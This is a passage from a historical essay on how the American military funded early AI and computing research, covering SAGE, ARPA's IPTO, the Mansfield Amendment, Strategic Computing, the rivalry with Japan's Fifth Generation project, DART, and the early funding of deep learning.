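| Logic Theorist, 1956 | Management research, and partly RAND's work on air defence | Air Force, almost entirely | None directly |
| Perceptron, from about 1956 | Psychology | Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, then mainly the Navy | Possible, but not the main aim |
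| MIT's AI project, from 1957 or 1958 | Mathematics and computing | A laboratory funded by the armed forces | None stated |

The claim that AI was first developed for the military is therefore mostly right about funding after the Dartmouth workshop, partly right about one of the ideas, and wrong about the researchers' purpose.

### The SAGE air defence system

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was designed to defend North America against bombers. The Air Force wanted such a defence after the Soviet atomic test of 1949. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to direction centres, where a computer combined them into one picture of the sky. Operators watched aircraft as dots on a screen and could point a light-sensitive "gun" at one to get information about it from the computer, which then calculated a course for an interceptor. The system was called semi-automatic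 because officers still decided whether to attack.

Its computer grew out of Whirlwind, which MIT had begun in 1944 as part of a flight simulator for the Navy. Jay Forrester, who led the work, decided in 1946 to build a general-purpose digital computer that could respond to events as they happened. His original budget was $875,000, but by 1947 he expected the computer to cost almost $3 million. By 1949 Whirlwind used nearly 65 per cent of the Office of Naval Research's mathematics budget, and the Navy planned to cut the project's annual funding from $1.15 million to $250,000. The Air Force rescued the project because it needed a computer that could keep up with moving aircraft.

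Forrester's team also replaced Whirlwind's unreliable storage tubes with magnetic-core memory, made of thousands of tiny rings that each store one binary digit as a direction of magnetisation. Core memory remained the standard for about twenty years. SAGE became outdated much sooner, since it began operating in 1958, a year after the Soviet Union tested a missile that no interceptor could stop.

IBM built the SAGE computers, and at the peak more than 7,000 of its employees worked on them. According to Communications of the ACM, the company earned more in the 1950s from custom military systems such as SAGE than from its standard computers. It also learned to manufacture core memory and to run many terminals from one machine, and it used this experience in the early 1960s to build a reservation system for American Airlines. RAND trained hundreds of programmers for SAGE, many of whom later moved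 to private firms.

These spin-offs were also by-products by the test used here. The Air Force would have paid for SAGE even if no airline had used its technology, and no airline would have funded the system itself. Private money could support electronics on a large scale where there were customers, as AT&T's telephone research in these years was mostly for civilian purposes. But computers had few private buyers, and the National Research Council estimates that the government provided about three-quarters of the computer field's funding in the 1950s.

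SAGE also changed how some people thought a computer could be used. Most users in the 1950s handed in a stack of punched cards and came back later for the results. At SAGE's consoles, and on the experimental computers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which developed the system, a person could ask the machine a question and see the answer on a screen at once. This impressed people including J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had joined an MIT study of air defence in 1951 and then consulted for the laboratory. In 1957 he drafted "The Truly SAGE System, or Toward a Man-Machine System for Thinking". Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, uses this manuscript to argue that Licklider's later plan for a network of computers was a transformation of SAGE.

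### How IPTO worked

The Defense Department created ARPA in early 1958, after Sputnik, with a first budget of $520 million. That was three times the budget of the National Science Foundation, the main civilian science agency, even though the foundation's budget had just tripled (*Extending Interactivity*, 2019). ARPA turned to computing three years later, when the Kennedy administration wanted better command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and send orders.

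A study for ARPA, finished in November 1961, warned that people commonly overrated what computers could do for commanders. But it recommended basic research on pattern perception, problem solving, learning and decision making, all of which AI researchers were already studying. In 1962 ARPA set up its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). Licklider, the office's first director, argued that AI was central to ARPA's mission because it was a key to advanced command-and-control systems.

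Licklider's first grants did not follow the study closely. Kita points out that eight of the first nine organisations Licklider funded in 1963 were working on time-sharing, which the study had not mentioned. In time-sharing, a large computer switches between its users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. Licklider called this an economical way for programmers to use a large, fast machine, but he had written in 1962 that cost mattered less in critical military systems such as SAGE. Early time-sharing systems also could not run the graphic displays that command centres needed.

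Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, found this puzzling. While at the Stanford Research Institute, he had asked ARPA for a small local computer with its own display so that he could study how people and machines work together. Licklider told him to connect a screen to a shared computer in Santa Monica, hundreds of miles away. Engelbart recalled that his first year was very unproductive for various reasons, and Kita concludes that Licklider's instruction slowed the work.

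According to Kita, Licklider favoured time-sharing because he already had a plan of his own. In a 1960 essay he had imagined a network of "thinking centers", which would combine the functions of a library with computers that helped people to reason. In April 1963 he sent the researchers he funded a memo addressed to the "Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network". In it he described in detail how an experimental psychologist might use such a network. He added only towards the end that the military needed solutions to many of the same problems.

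IPTO gave large grants to a few centres instead of small ones to many. Most of its AI money went to MIT, Carnegie, Stanford (where McCarthy moved in the early 1960s) and, from 1966, the Stanford Research Institute. IPTO held no formal competitive review and did not require researchers to promise specific results. Project MAC, a time-sharing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few set objectives. That share, roughly $770,000 a year, was about a hundred times the Rockefeller Foundation's grant for the Dartmouth workshop. Licklider, who had taught at MIT before he joined ARPA, later became Project MAC's director.

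ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Newell said that support on this scale "had not been in our wildest imaginings" before ARPA arrived. The National Science Foundation helped universities buy computers but made few grants for computing research, so researchers who disliked military money had few alternatives.

Some projects had a stated military aim but pursued more general research. The Stanford Research Institute set out to build automatons that could gather information in a hostile environment, as an army scout does. The result was Shakey, a wheeled robot with a camera that planned routes through a set of rooms and pushed blocks around. Building it required basic research on planning, vision and language, and researchers kept using the methods after the robot was retired.

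### Military money without nuclear secrecy

AI researchers published most of their work. McCarthy described LISP in a journal in 1960, and Rosenblatt explained the theory of the perceptron in a book that anyone could buy. McCarthy also visited the Soviet Union five times during the 1960s, while ARPA was supporting his work. American weapons physicists could not have discussed their work so freely in Moscow.

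Military funding alone therefore did not make AI research as secret as nuclear research. No law like the Atomic Energy Act covered AI, and officials had little reason to want one, since the LISP paper would not have brought a Soviet reader any closer to a weapon. But not all military computing was open, and codebreaking remained as secret as it had been with Colossus.

Competition with the Soviet Union motivated both SAGE and ARPA, but it led to little racing in AI itself. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that the Soviet Union's commitment to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, could give it a large economic advantage. By then the Pentagon had created IPTO for a different reason. Grants without fixed deliverables also put little pressure on researchers to finish first.

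### Did the money change the research?

Historians agree that the military paid for most early AI, but they disagree about how much this influenced what researchers studied. In *The Closed World* (1996), Paul Edwards argued that AI under ARPA became part of an American attempt to enclose the country in a protective bubble of high technology. He thought the military's need for command and control had fundamentally shaped Licklider's idea of interactive computing. Licklider's career is the best evidence for this, because he learned about interactive computers from an air defence project and then decided which laboratories ARPA would fund. The 1961 study also supports Edwards, because even before Licklider took office it recommended research on learning and problem solving as a way to improve command systems. Kita's findings fit Edwards's argument less well. Licklider may have taken the idea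 of a network from SAGE, but he then favoured a technology that suited his plan for libraries and thinkers better than it suited commanders.

Jonnie Penn's doctoral thesis, *Inventing Intelligence*, looks for military influence in the researchers' concepts as well as their grants. Penn compares the early careers of Simon, Rosenblatt, McCarthy and Minsky between about 1952 and 1961, and connects their work to the priorities of the American military and industry. His clearest case is Simon, whose AI he traces to management science and to operations research, the mathematical study of decisions, which had grown rapidly through military planning in the Second World War. A program that searches through options to reach a goal has much in common with that kind of planning. But not all the influences Penn finds were military. He traces Rosenblatt's work to statistics and the economics of Friedrich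 Hayek, and McCarthy's partly to teaching.

In *Artificial Whiteness* (2020), Yarden Katz argued that changes in AI's methods distract from its consistent service to militarism, American imperialism and capitalism. The funding record supports him on one point, that military sponsorship continued whichever method was in favour. The Air Force paid for the Logic Theorist, and the Navy paid for the rival perceptron. But because the sponsors were willing to pay for opposite approaches, it is harder to say what they changed.

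Haigh takes nearly the opposite view and is inclined to see the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. Philip Agre, who trained in AI at MIT and later became a critic of the field, wrote that if AI was a servant of the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master". Military agencies supplied about 80 per cent of all federal research money in the 1950s, and AI received a small part of what they spent on computing. Researchers in most technical fields took military money, so taking it is weak evidence of what they wanted. Minsky claimed that Defense Department funding was less corrupting than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have been.

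Much of the evidence for this view comes from people who received the money and had reason to defend it. McCarthy said in a 1989 interview that ARPA never tried to influence his work once it had approved a grant. Searson (2022) quotes the interview in *The computer got it wrong*, an undergraduate history thesis, but replies that ARPA still controlled which projects it approved. One of her examples is a 1968 Stanford project on computers that could see and handle objects. McCarthy wrote that such systems might be faster, stronger, cheaper or "more expendable" than people. Searson suggests a possible link to autonomous weapons, but the same qualities could also have been useful in factories.

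Historians of physics had a similar dispute earlier. Paul Forman argued in "Behind Quantum Electronics" (1987) that military money had redirected American physics towards techniques and devices that the armed forces could use. The maser, the forerunner of the laser, came from a laboratory at Columbia University that the armed services supported under the same programme as MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics. Forman thought physicists had kept an illusion of independence while their sponsors' needs changed what they studied. Daniel Kevles replied in "Cold War and Hot Physics" (1990) that military support had shaped physics, but that Forman was wrong to assume a true course from which it had strayed.

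Kevles's reply makes it harder to call military influence a distortion, but it leaves open how large the influence was. Forman's argument also shows why McCarthy's testimony cannot settle that question. Suppose twenty research groups apply for ten grants, and half work on problems useful for command and control. A sponsor that ignored military usefulness would fund about five useful projects. A sponsor that preferred useful projects might fund eight, then not interfere with any of the ten groups it funded. Every funded researcher could truthfully report complete freedom, yet the share of funded projects that were useful to the military would have risen from 50 to 80 per cent. The funded groups would also train more students, who would carry the same interests into their careers.

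### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Comparing grant proposals with the work that followed would help test whether the founders diverted military money. If they did, they should have promised military results and then made little effort to deliver them. McCarthy said in the same interview that he supported hardly anything that was not in his proposals, which counts against diversion in this literal sense. If those proposals were openly about general research, ARPA knew what it was funding. The proposals ARPA rejected, and the reasons it gave Congress for the ones it accepted, would reveal more about its preferences.

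The Dartmouth proposal of 1955, written before the military money arrived, listed language, neural networks, abstraction and machines that improve themselves. These topics overlap with those in ARPA's 1961 study, which suggests that the Pentagon adopted an agenda that researchers already had. The overlap is weaker evidence about later choices, such as the emphasis on time-sharing and robots, which appeared once ARPA was funding the work.

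Civilian agencies also paid for early AI research. DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from chemical measurements, began in 1965 with a grant from NASA, the civilian space agency, which hoped to land unmanned spacecraft on other planets. ARPA also supported it later. Because the project satisfied both agencies, its content probably owed little to the military. In Edinburgh, Donald Michie, a former Bletchley Park codebreaker, led a laboratory funded mainly by British civilian research councils. It studied game playing, problem solving and robots that could see and handle objects, much as military-funded American laboratories did.

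These similarities support Haigh's view, but the laboratories were not independent of each other. Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's founders, had been Simon's student when the Air Force and the Navy were paying for most of Simon's AI research, and the Edinburgh researchers followed American work closely. A fair test would need a laboratory that had not learned the subject from military-funded ones, and by the mid-1960s there were few, if any. It is easier to study what happened when the sponsor's demands changed. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required Defense Department research to have a direct military purpose. If ARPA had already been selecting projects for their military value, the amendment should have made little difference to what the laboratories did.

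## 1969 to 1993: military relevance and the race with Japan

### The Mansfield Amendment

During the Vietnam War many members of Congress came to think that the armed forces had too much influence over university science. In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana added an amendment to the bill that authorised defence spending for fiscal year 1970. The amendment became section 203 of Public Law 91-121 on 19 November and barred the Defense Department from spending the money on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Mansfield wanted civilian agencies such as the National Science Foundation to support the excluded projects.

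The rule lasted less than a year in that form. In October 1970 Congress replaced it with section 204 of Public Law 91-441, which required only that the secretary of defense judge a project to have a "potential relationship" to a military function.

Histories give the amendment various dates. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) places it in the defence act of 1970, which was the act's fiscal year. The book also describes it as a ban on basic research, although the text allowed basic research with a clear military use. An article in *Communications of the ACM* describes a law that explicitly barred ARPA from funding work not directly related to military needs, and dates it to 1973. The article cites no statute, and its description is so close to the 1969 text that the date is probably a mistake, though Congress may have put a separate limit on ARPA's budget in 1973. ARPA had already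 become DARPA, with the D for Defense, in 1972.

### What changed in the laboratories

At first the amendment mainly changed the paperwork. Lawrence Roberts, who became IPTO's director in 1969, set up a formal AI programme with its own budget line, and his office began asking researchers for interim reports and more tangible results. Roberts later recalled that IPTO emphasised the possible impact of AI instead of the theory in its submissions to Congress, and added development work so that it could defend the whole programme. The National Research Council found that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much".

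The larger change came in 1975, when George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer, became DARPA's director. He complained that the agency had turned into "NSF West", a second National Science Foundation across the Potomac. He asked what was new about every proposal, how to measure its success and what it would achieve by the halfway point. He said AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon" after they told him that his job was to give money to good people without asking questions.

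At the start of the 1970s, about 60 per cent of IPTO's money went to basic research and 40 per cent to applied. According to Roland and Shiman, Heilmeier roughly reversed those shares while holding total funding steady. He favoured projects such as a simulated Navy command centre, and he did not object to the office's work on computer networks, which already had military users.

Heilmeier had so much to change that ARPA cannot have been choosing AI projects mainly for their immediate usefulness. This supports Haigh's picture of an indulgent sponsor in the 1960s. The law explains only part of the change, because Heilmeier arrived nearly five years after Congress weakened it. A director who thought like Licklider could have kept funding general research and called it potentially useful.

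### The speech programme and Dragon Systems

In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to developing computers that could understand continuous speech. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had advised against it. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people.

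Five years later Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems and the Boston firm BBN a third. Nobody tested a fourth, which the Stanford Research Institute had built with another company. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. It compared incoming sounds with a network of all the sentences its grammar allowed, so a restrictive grammar made the task much easier. DARPA and the researchers had not settled the details of the test at the outset and could not agree afterwards whether HARPY had passed. DARPA ended the programme without paying for the second five years that Roberts had planned. Licklider thought the programme had met its main objectives but had produced no device impressive enough to save it.

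The programme's most successful approach came from two graduate students, James and Janet Baker. Most of their colleagues tried to give the computer knowledge of grammar and the subject under discussion. The Bakers used hidden Markov models, which treat the words as a hidden sequence that the computer has to infer from the sounds. For each possible word, the program multiplies the probability that the word would produce the sound by the probability that it would follow the previous word.

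Suppose that a speaker says "turn right". The second sound fits "right" and "write" equally well, with a probability of 0.5 each. If "right" follows "turn" once in 20 times and "write" does so once in 10,000, the scores are 0.025 and 0.00005, and the program prefers "right" by 500 to 1. It needs no rule of grammar to do this, only counts from a large amount of text. (The figures are invented.)

The Bakers moved to IBM in 1975, where their program took about an hour to decode one sentence. They then moved to a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, and in 1982 they founded Dragon Systems. From 1986 DARPA gave the firm a series of contracts. In 1997 Dragon released a dictation program that ran on ordinary computers and had a vocabulary of 23,000 words. IBM released a competitor weeks later, and together the two companies sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year.

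By the stricter test used here, dictation software is closer to a case of independent demand than to a by-product of military research. DARPA did pay for the Bakers' early work, and mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon research centre, had developed the theory behind it. But Bell Labs had studied speech recognition since the 1950s, and IBM kept investing after DARPA stopped, so civilian firms would probably have paid for such software anyway, though perhaps later.

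### The Lighthill report and the supposed funding collapse

In Britain, a civilian agency made the deeper cuts. The Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, to review the field. In his 1973 report, he approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but saw little value in trying to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. He was especially critical of robotics. Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important AI laboratory.

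The report's influence in the United States is disputed. The Defense Department set up a panel to review DARPA's AI work, and DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later ran IPTO, said the report "didn't affect this country".

Many accounts nevertheless describe 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter", when money and confidence disappeared. Haigh tested this against the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, while the society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, also calls the period immensely fruitful, even though people inside and outside the field doubted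 it.

Membership shows how many people were interested in AI, and interest takes much less money to sustain than research. Inflation is a better objection to Haigh. American consumer prices rose by nearly half between 1970 and 1976, so a laboratory whose grant stayed the same in dollars would have lost almost a third of its purchasing power. DARPA's whole budget, adjusted for inflation, also fell steadily over those years. The leading laboratories could truthfully have complained of hard times while their grants hardly changed in dollars. Even so, their losses were much smaller than those of machine translation after 1966, when a government panel reported poor progress and American funding largely ended.

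### How DARPA sold Strategic Computing

Robert Kahn, who had helped design the internet's protocols, took over IPTO in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow. He thought faster chips, computers with many processors working in parallel, and AI were all ready for rapid progress. In September 1982 he proposed a six-year programme costing between $648 million and $730 million. He expected most specific applications to come afterwards, in defence "or any other area".

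Kahn justified the money by pointing to competition from Japan. In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had announced a ten-year project to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers that could reason and understand language. Kahn noted that Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade, and he called AI the last bastion of American leadership in computing.

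DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was less worried. Roland and Shiman report that he did not consider the Fifth Generation a major threat, but saw it as a rationale and a "potent political lever" for winning new money. After trying out the idea on Capitol Hill, he told Kahn that Congress would want to know what the armed forces would get and when. Kahn resisted, comparing the demand to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark, before they set out, to describe what they would find.

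In his next draft, in May 1983, Kahn called the programme an engineering effort, promised three military applications and named the Soviet Union as the rival instead of Japan. He proposed $689 million for the first phase, of which only $130.5 million, or 19 per cent, would go to the applications. The technical core changed little, which suggests that the military purpose and the choice of rival served more to persuade Congress than to decide what researchers would study.

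DARPA announced the Strategic Computing programme later that year, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. Much of the press and many computer scientists linked it to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, because DARPA had first described the programme to Congress three weeks after his speech on the shield. Roland and Shiman call the evidence for a link circumstantial but impressive. Cooper mentioned the two together in testimony, and in 1984 DARPA moved its work on radiation-resistant chips to the missile defence programme.

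DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but withdrew its support before they finished, and it never gave them full access to its records. They relied heavily on interviews and papers that former officials had kept at home. Their account of Cooper's motives therefore rests partly on what he remembered years later, although the successive drafts support it.

### The three demonstrations

Each of the armed services was to receive one application. The Good Science Project, an American group that studies research funding, traces all three applications from plan to result, drawing largely on Roland and Shiman.

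| Application | What it was to do | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle, for the Army | Scout more than 30 miles across country at nearly 40 miles an hour, find its own route and report back | Followed roads at 20 km/h in 1986 and crossed rough ground in 1987; DARPA cancelled it in 1988 |
| Pilot's Associate, for the Air Force | Advise a pilot on faults, threats, tactics and changes of plan, partly by voice | Worked in simulators; faltered around 1991 without entering service |
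| Battle Management, mainly for the Navy | Track forces, predict the enemy's actions and compare plans | Cut some planning tasks at Pearl Harbor from 15 hours to 90 minutes by 1987 |

The land vehicle needed a small computer that could execute at least 10 billion instructions a second, when ordinary machines managed 30 or 40 million. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA official in charge, asked computer vision experts how quickly they could make progress. He thought their answers were too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent".

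The contractor, Martin Marietta, passed its first test in May 1985, when the vehicle followed a road for 1,000 metres in about 1,000 seconds, a walking pace. Software searched the picture from a video camera for the edges of the road and steered between them. When the picture seemed unreliable, the software used a path inferred from earlier images. Later versions added a laser scanner to measure the distance to obstacles. But a change in the light or a shadow across the road could make the vehicle behave quite differently from one day to the next.

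Martin Marietta soon spent most of its effort preparing for the next demonstration. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the test road but would have failed in a car park. In November 1987 a review panel heard that the company was looking for existing techniques instead of using new research, and DARPA dropped the timetable. The Army had never asked for the vehicle, and one officer objected that it was huge, slow and painted white.

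DARPA had also paid Carnegie Mellon to build a cheaper vehicle, the NavLab, with no annual demonstrations to prepare for. In 1988 a student there, Dean Pomerleau, trained a small neural network to steer using about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads. In 1995 a later NavLab, using another of his systems, steered itself for 98 per cent of a drive across the United States. The Good Science Project argues that the land vehicle may therefore have done more for research than the other two applications combined. But this credits the official project with work that succeeded partly because it didn't have to meet that project's deadlines.

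The Pilot's Associate combined five expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft each paid half the cost of its own work, hoping it would help win the contract for the next fighter. In March 1988 Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve and suggested how to evade an attack, but it took 180 minutes to process a 30-minute flight. DARPA's planners had expected faster computers to solve the speed problem, and they were largely right. But the software also could not reliably recognise another aircraft's manoeuvres or predict where they would lead, which was a harder problem.

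Battle Management succeeded because its developers worked beside the people who would use it. They set up a room near the fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor that received the same live data, and naval officers tried each new version there. Secrecy hindered work on the related system for individual ships. Many of the Carnegie Mellon researchers had no security clearance, and some did not want one, so they tested their programs on invented data and handed them to the Navy twice a year to find out whether they worked. This secrecy was far milder than nuclear secrecy because it covered the data but not the methods.

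DARPA never built the thinking machine it had promised. By 1993 it had dropped the programme's name and moved the most successful part, computers with many processors, into a new effort called high-performance computing.

### Who paid for AI research in the 1980s

Strategic Computing greatly increased federal spending on AI and shifted more of it to applied work. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the National Research Council.

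| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86 |
| Military share of basic | 73% | 74% | 71% | 69% | 59% |
| Applied research | 61.5 | 94 | 170.5 | 171.5 | 188 |
| Military share of applied | 92% | 91% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Total | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Strategic Computing's part of the total | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |

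Civilian agencies nearly tripled their spending on basic AI research, from $12 million to $35 million, so the military share of basic research fell. The military share of basic and applied research combined was 84 per cent in both 1984 and 1988, because applied research grew faster and was almost entirely military. The distinction between basic and applied research is somewhat arbitrary, as the National Research Council warns. DARPA budgeted all of Strategic Computing as applied research, though Kahn had designed much of it to answer basic questions.

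About 60 per cent of the programme's money went to industry, and more than 20 of its 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies. The programme also attracted private investors to firms that sold expert systems and special computers for running LISP. Military funding could start an AI industry but could not sustain it without enough satisfied civilian customers. The market collapsed in the late 1980s, when ordinary workstations became able to do the LISP computers' work for less money and customers found that expert systems failed when circumstances changed slightly.

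### Was there a race with Japan?

Researchers and some companies genuinely feared Japan. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, said that when he learned of Japan's Fifth Generation project he "got on the horn and started screaming". In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, a popular book that urged Americans to respond. Feigenbaum had co-founded companies that sold expert systems, so he stood to gain from a response, though he had believed in the technology for years.

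American firms reacted without waiting for the Pentagon. Nineteen of them had joined a shared research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, by the time it opened in September 1983. Over the next eight years they put about $300 million into it. Many founding members were wary of government money and the interference that might come with it. In 1984 Congress relaxed competition law to reduce the legal risk of such partnerships.

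Japan's project was civilian and fairly open. The trade ministry presented its plans at an international conference in Tokyo in 1981, and a new institute carried them out from 1982. Its engineers wanted to show that Japan could do original research instead of copying IBM. They based their machines on logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives the answers. By 1992 they had built parallel computers with hundreds of processors, but the machines did not understand language as people do, and Japanese manufacturers showed little interest in selling them. The ministry offered the software free to anyone.

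Kahn had reported that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. The Japanese government spent roughly $400 million on the Fifth Generation over about a decade, while the US federal government spent $1,046 million on AI in the five years from 1984 to 1988. The comparison is imperfect because Japanese companies did other AI research, but the United States was not falling behind in funding.

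European governments also responded to Japan. Britain began the Alvey Programme in 1983, with about £200 million of public money and £150 million from industry. The trade ministry was the largest public sponsor, and the Ministry of Defence paid a smaller part. The programme brought money back to British AI ten years after the Lighthill report, under the less provocative name of "intelligent knowledge-based systems". In 1984 the European Community started ESPRIT, which split research costs with companies to help European firms compete with American and Japanese ones. The two programmes trained researchers and taught companies to work together, but neither gave Europe a computer industry equal to that of the United States or Japan.

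China's 863 programme had a more military origin. In March 1986 four scientists who had worked on the country's nuclear, missile and satellite programmes wrote to China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, warning that the Strategic Defense Initiative and European plans would leave China behind in high technology. Deng approved within days, and the programme took its name from the year and month. He asked for it to combine military and civilian work, with priority for civilian work. It covered seven fields, including biotechnology, energy and computing. The computing group first considered following Japan's Fifth Generation, then turned to parallel computers and completed one called Dawning-1 in 1993. The programme was therefore a response to American plans for missile defence much more than to Strategic Computing, and it lasted even though the United States never built the planned missile shield.

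These projects were at most a weak race by the definition used here. Fear of Japan led American researchers, companies and members of Congress to speed up, but there is little sign that Japan sped up in response. The official who did most to promote the American programme did not share the fear. The stakes were also lower than in 1942. A country that wrongly trusted its rival would have lost sales and, later, some military advantage, whereas the physicists of the Manhattan Project thought they might lose the war.

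The military origin of AI does not explain the rivalry with Japan. Japan was an American ally, its project was civilian, and the original worry was about trade. But the Pentagon's long sponsorship of AI had made DARPA the agency with the money, contacts and experience to respond. The United States had no equivalent of Japan's trade ministry, and by the late 1980s some Americans were calling for a civilian DARPA to do the job instead.

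### The computer scientists' protest

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who had worked for DARPA. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility grew out of a 1981 electronic discussion among Palo Alto researchers who feared nuclear war. In 1984 Severo Ornstein, who had helped build the ARPANET, published an assessment of Strategic Computing with two other members, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman. They argued that an AI system can handle only the kinds of situation its designers have foreseen, and that war constantly produces unforeseen ones. More research might widen the range but would not remove the problem, and confidence in the machines could tempt governments to rely on them in the most critical situations.

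They were particularly alarmed by the prediction in DARPA's plan that commanders defending against nuclear missiles would have so little time that they would probably have to depend almost completely on automated systems. Faster weapons would then justify more automation, which would leave people even less time to notice a mistake.

Officials presented the programme's systems as assistants to human commanders, and the Pilot's Associate and the Navy's planning tools fitted that description. Missile defence was harder to present that way. According to press reports of a Senate hearing in April 1984, Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if a president used the planned shield by mistake. Cooper replied that the technology might make it impossible for the president to make a mistake. Biden said this answer had convinced him that he did not want Cooper in charge of the programme.

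Cooper's reply did not address the critics' doubt that anyone could build and test software reliable enough to prevent such mistakes. The programme's own results tended to support that doubt. Shadows confused the land vehicle on a familiar test road, and the Pilot's Associate struggled to interpret other aircraft. In the 1980s nobody knew how to build reliable systems, although these failures do not prove that it was impossible.

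### Did DART repay the investment?

Supporters of military AI often point to DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. American planners used it in 1990 and 1991 to schedule the movement of troops and supplies for the Gulf War. A planner could change an assumption, such as the number of ships available, and see within hours where the schedule would break down. Earlier methods might have taken weeks.

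The best-known claim about DART is that it repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI over thirty years. The National Research Council traces an earlier version to a 1994 report by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which paraphrased a former DARPA director as saying that DART had "justified" the agency's entire investment in AI. The association represented AI researchers and was arguing for their funding. Later retellings, including one in a leading AI textbook, changed "justified" to "paid back". The two claims are different, since a general may think a tool is worth any price in wartime even if it saves no money.

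The claim that DART repaid DARPA's investment in AI comes without a calculation of what DART saved. DARPA spent about $735 million on AI between 1984 and 1988, according to the National Research Council's figures, so the tool would have had to save at least that much to cover those five years, and more to cover the two decades of grants before them. Savings on that scale are conceivable in a war that cost about $60 billion, but nobody has shown that they occurred. DART is still good evidence that AI research eventually gave the armed forces something they valued.

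## 1990 to 2016: commercial computing overtakes the military

### Why the flow reversed

In 1962 the US government bought all the integrated circuits that American firms produced, mainly for missiles and spacecraft. By the mid-1990s the armed forces bought at most a few per cent of the country's chips. Military orders had paid for the first factories, but civilian customers then bought far more chips, first for business machines and later for personal computers, telephones and games. Designing a chip and equipping a factory cost about the same however many chips a firm sold, so firms that sold millions could spend more on each new design and still charge less. These firms also replaced their products every year or two, while a weapon could take a decade to enter service with the electronics chosen at the start of its design.

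The end of the Cold War also gave the Pentagon a budgetary reason to buy commercial technology. American defence spending fell by about a third in real terms between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s. In June 1994 the defence secretary, William Perry, told the services to buy to commercial standards where they could and to justify any use of special military ones. The Pentagon had bought civilian goods before, but Perry's instruction made this practice, known as spin-on, official policy.

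In 2010 the Air Force Research Laboratory built a supercomputer from about 1,760 PlayStation 3 consoles for roughly $2 million and used it to process radar images, among other things. No military programme could have developed a comparable chip for that price, but Sony and its partners had spread the cost of the design over tens of millions of players.

Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) found in *Opening up Military Innovation* that the main defence contractors merged into far fewer companies, and that the quality of their inventions declined relative to the rest of the private sector even though their profits and assets grew. Military technology had also shifted somewhat, from large special-purpose platforms such as nuclear submarines towards technologies that civilians use too and that newcomers can improve one part at a time.

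The Defense Department was still the world's largest single investor in research and development, but much of its money went into particular weapons. In computing, companies could now outspend its research agency, DARPA. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $13.9 billion on research and development in 2016, nearly five times DARPA's whole budget. The comparison is rough, because much of Alphabet's money went into products.

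### Who paid for deep learning

The perceptron of the 1950s could adjust only one layer of connections, while a deep-learning network can adjust many. In a network that recognises pictures, the early layers come to respond to edges and the later ones to shapes and whole objects. These networks are usually trained by backpropagation. A program compares the network's answer with the correct one, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each connection slightly. It repeats this for millions of examples.

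David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986, with funding from the Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation. The foundation was private, but its money came from the sale of a company that RAND had set up to write software for SAGE, the air defence system. AT&T's customers paid for Yann LeCun's work at Bell Labs, where he soon used backpropagation to train networks that read handwritten digits. Banks later used these networks to read cheques.

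By the late 1990s most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks. Hinton led a group at the University of Toronto, where he had moved from Carnegie Mellon in 1987, partly because he did not want to take Pentagon money. Yoshua Bengio led another at the University of Montreal. Canadian research councils supported both groups, and in 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which relies on governments and private donors, began a programme under Hinton that brought them together with LeCun and others. The grants were small, but they kept the research going when few other sponsors wanted to fund it.

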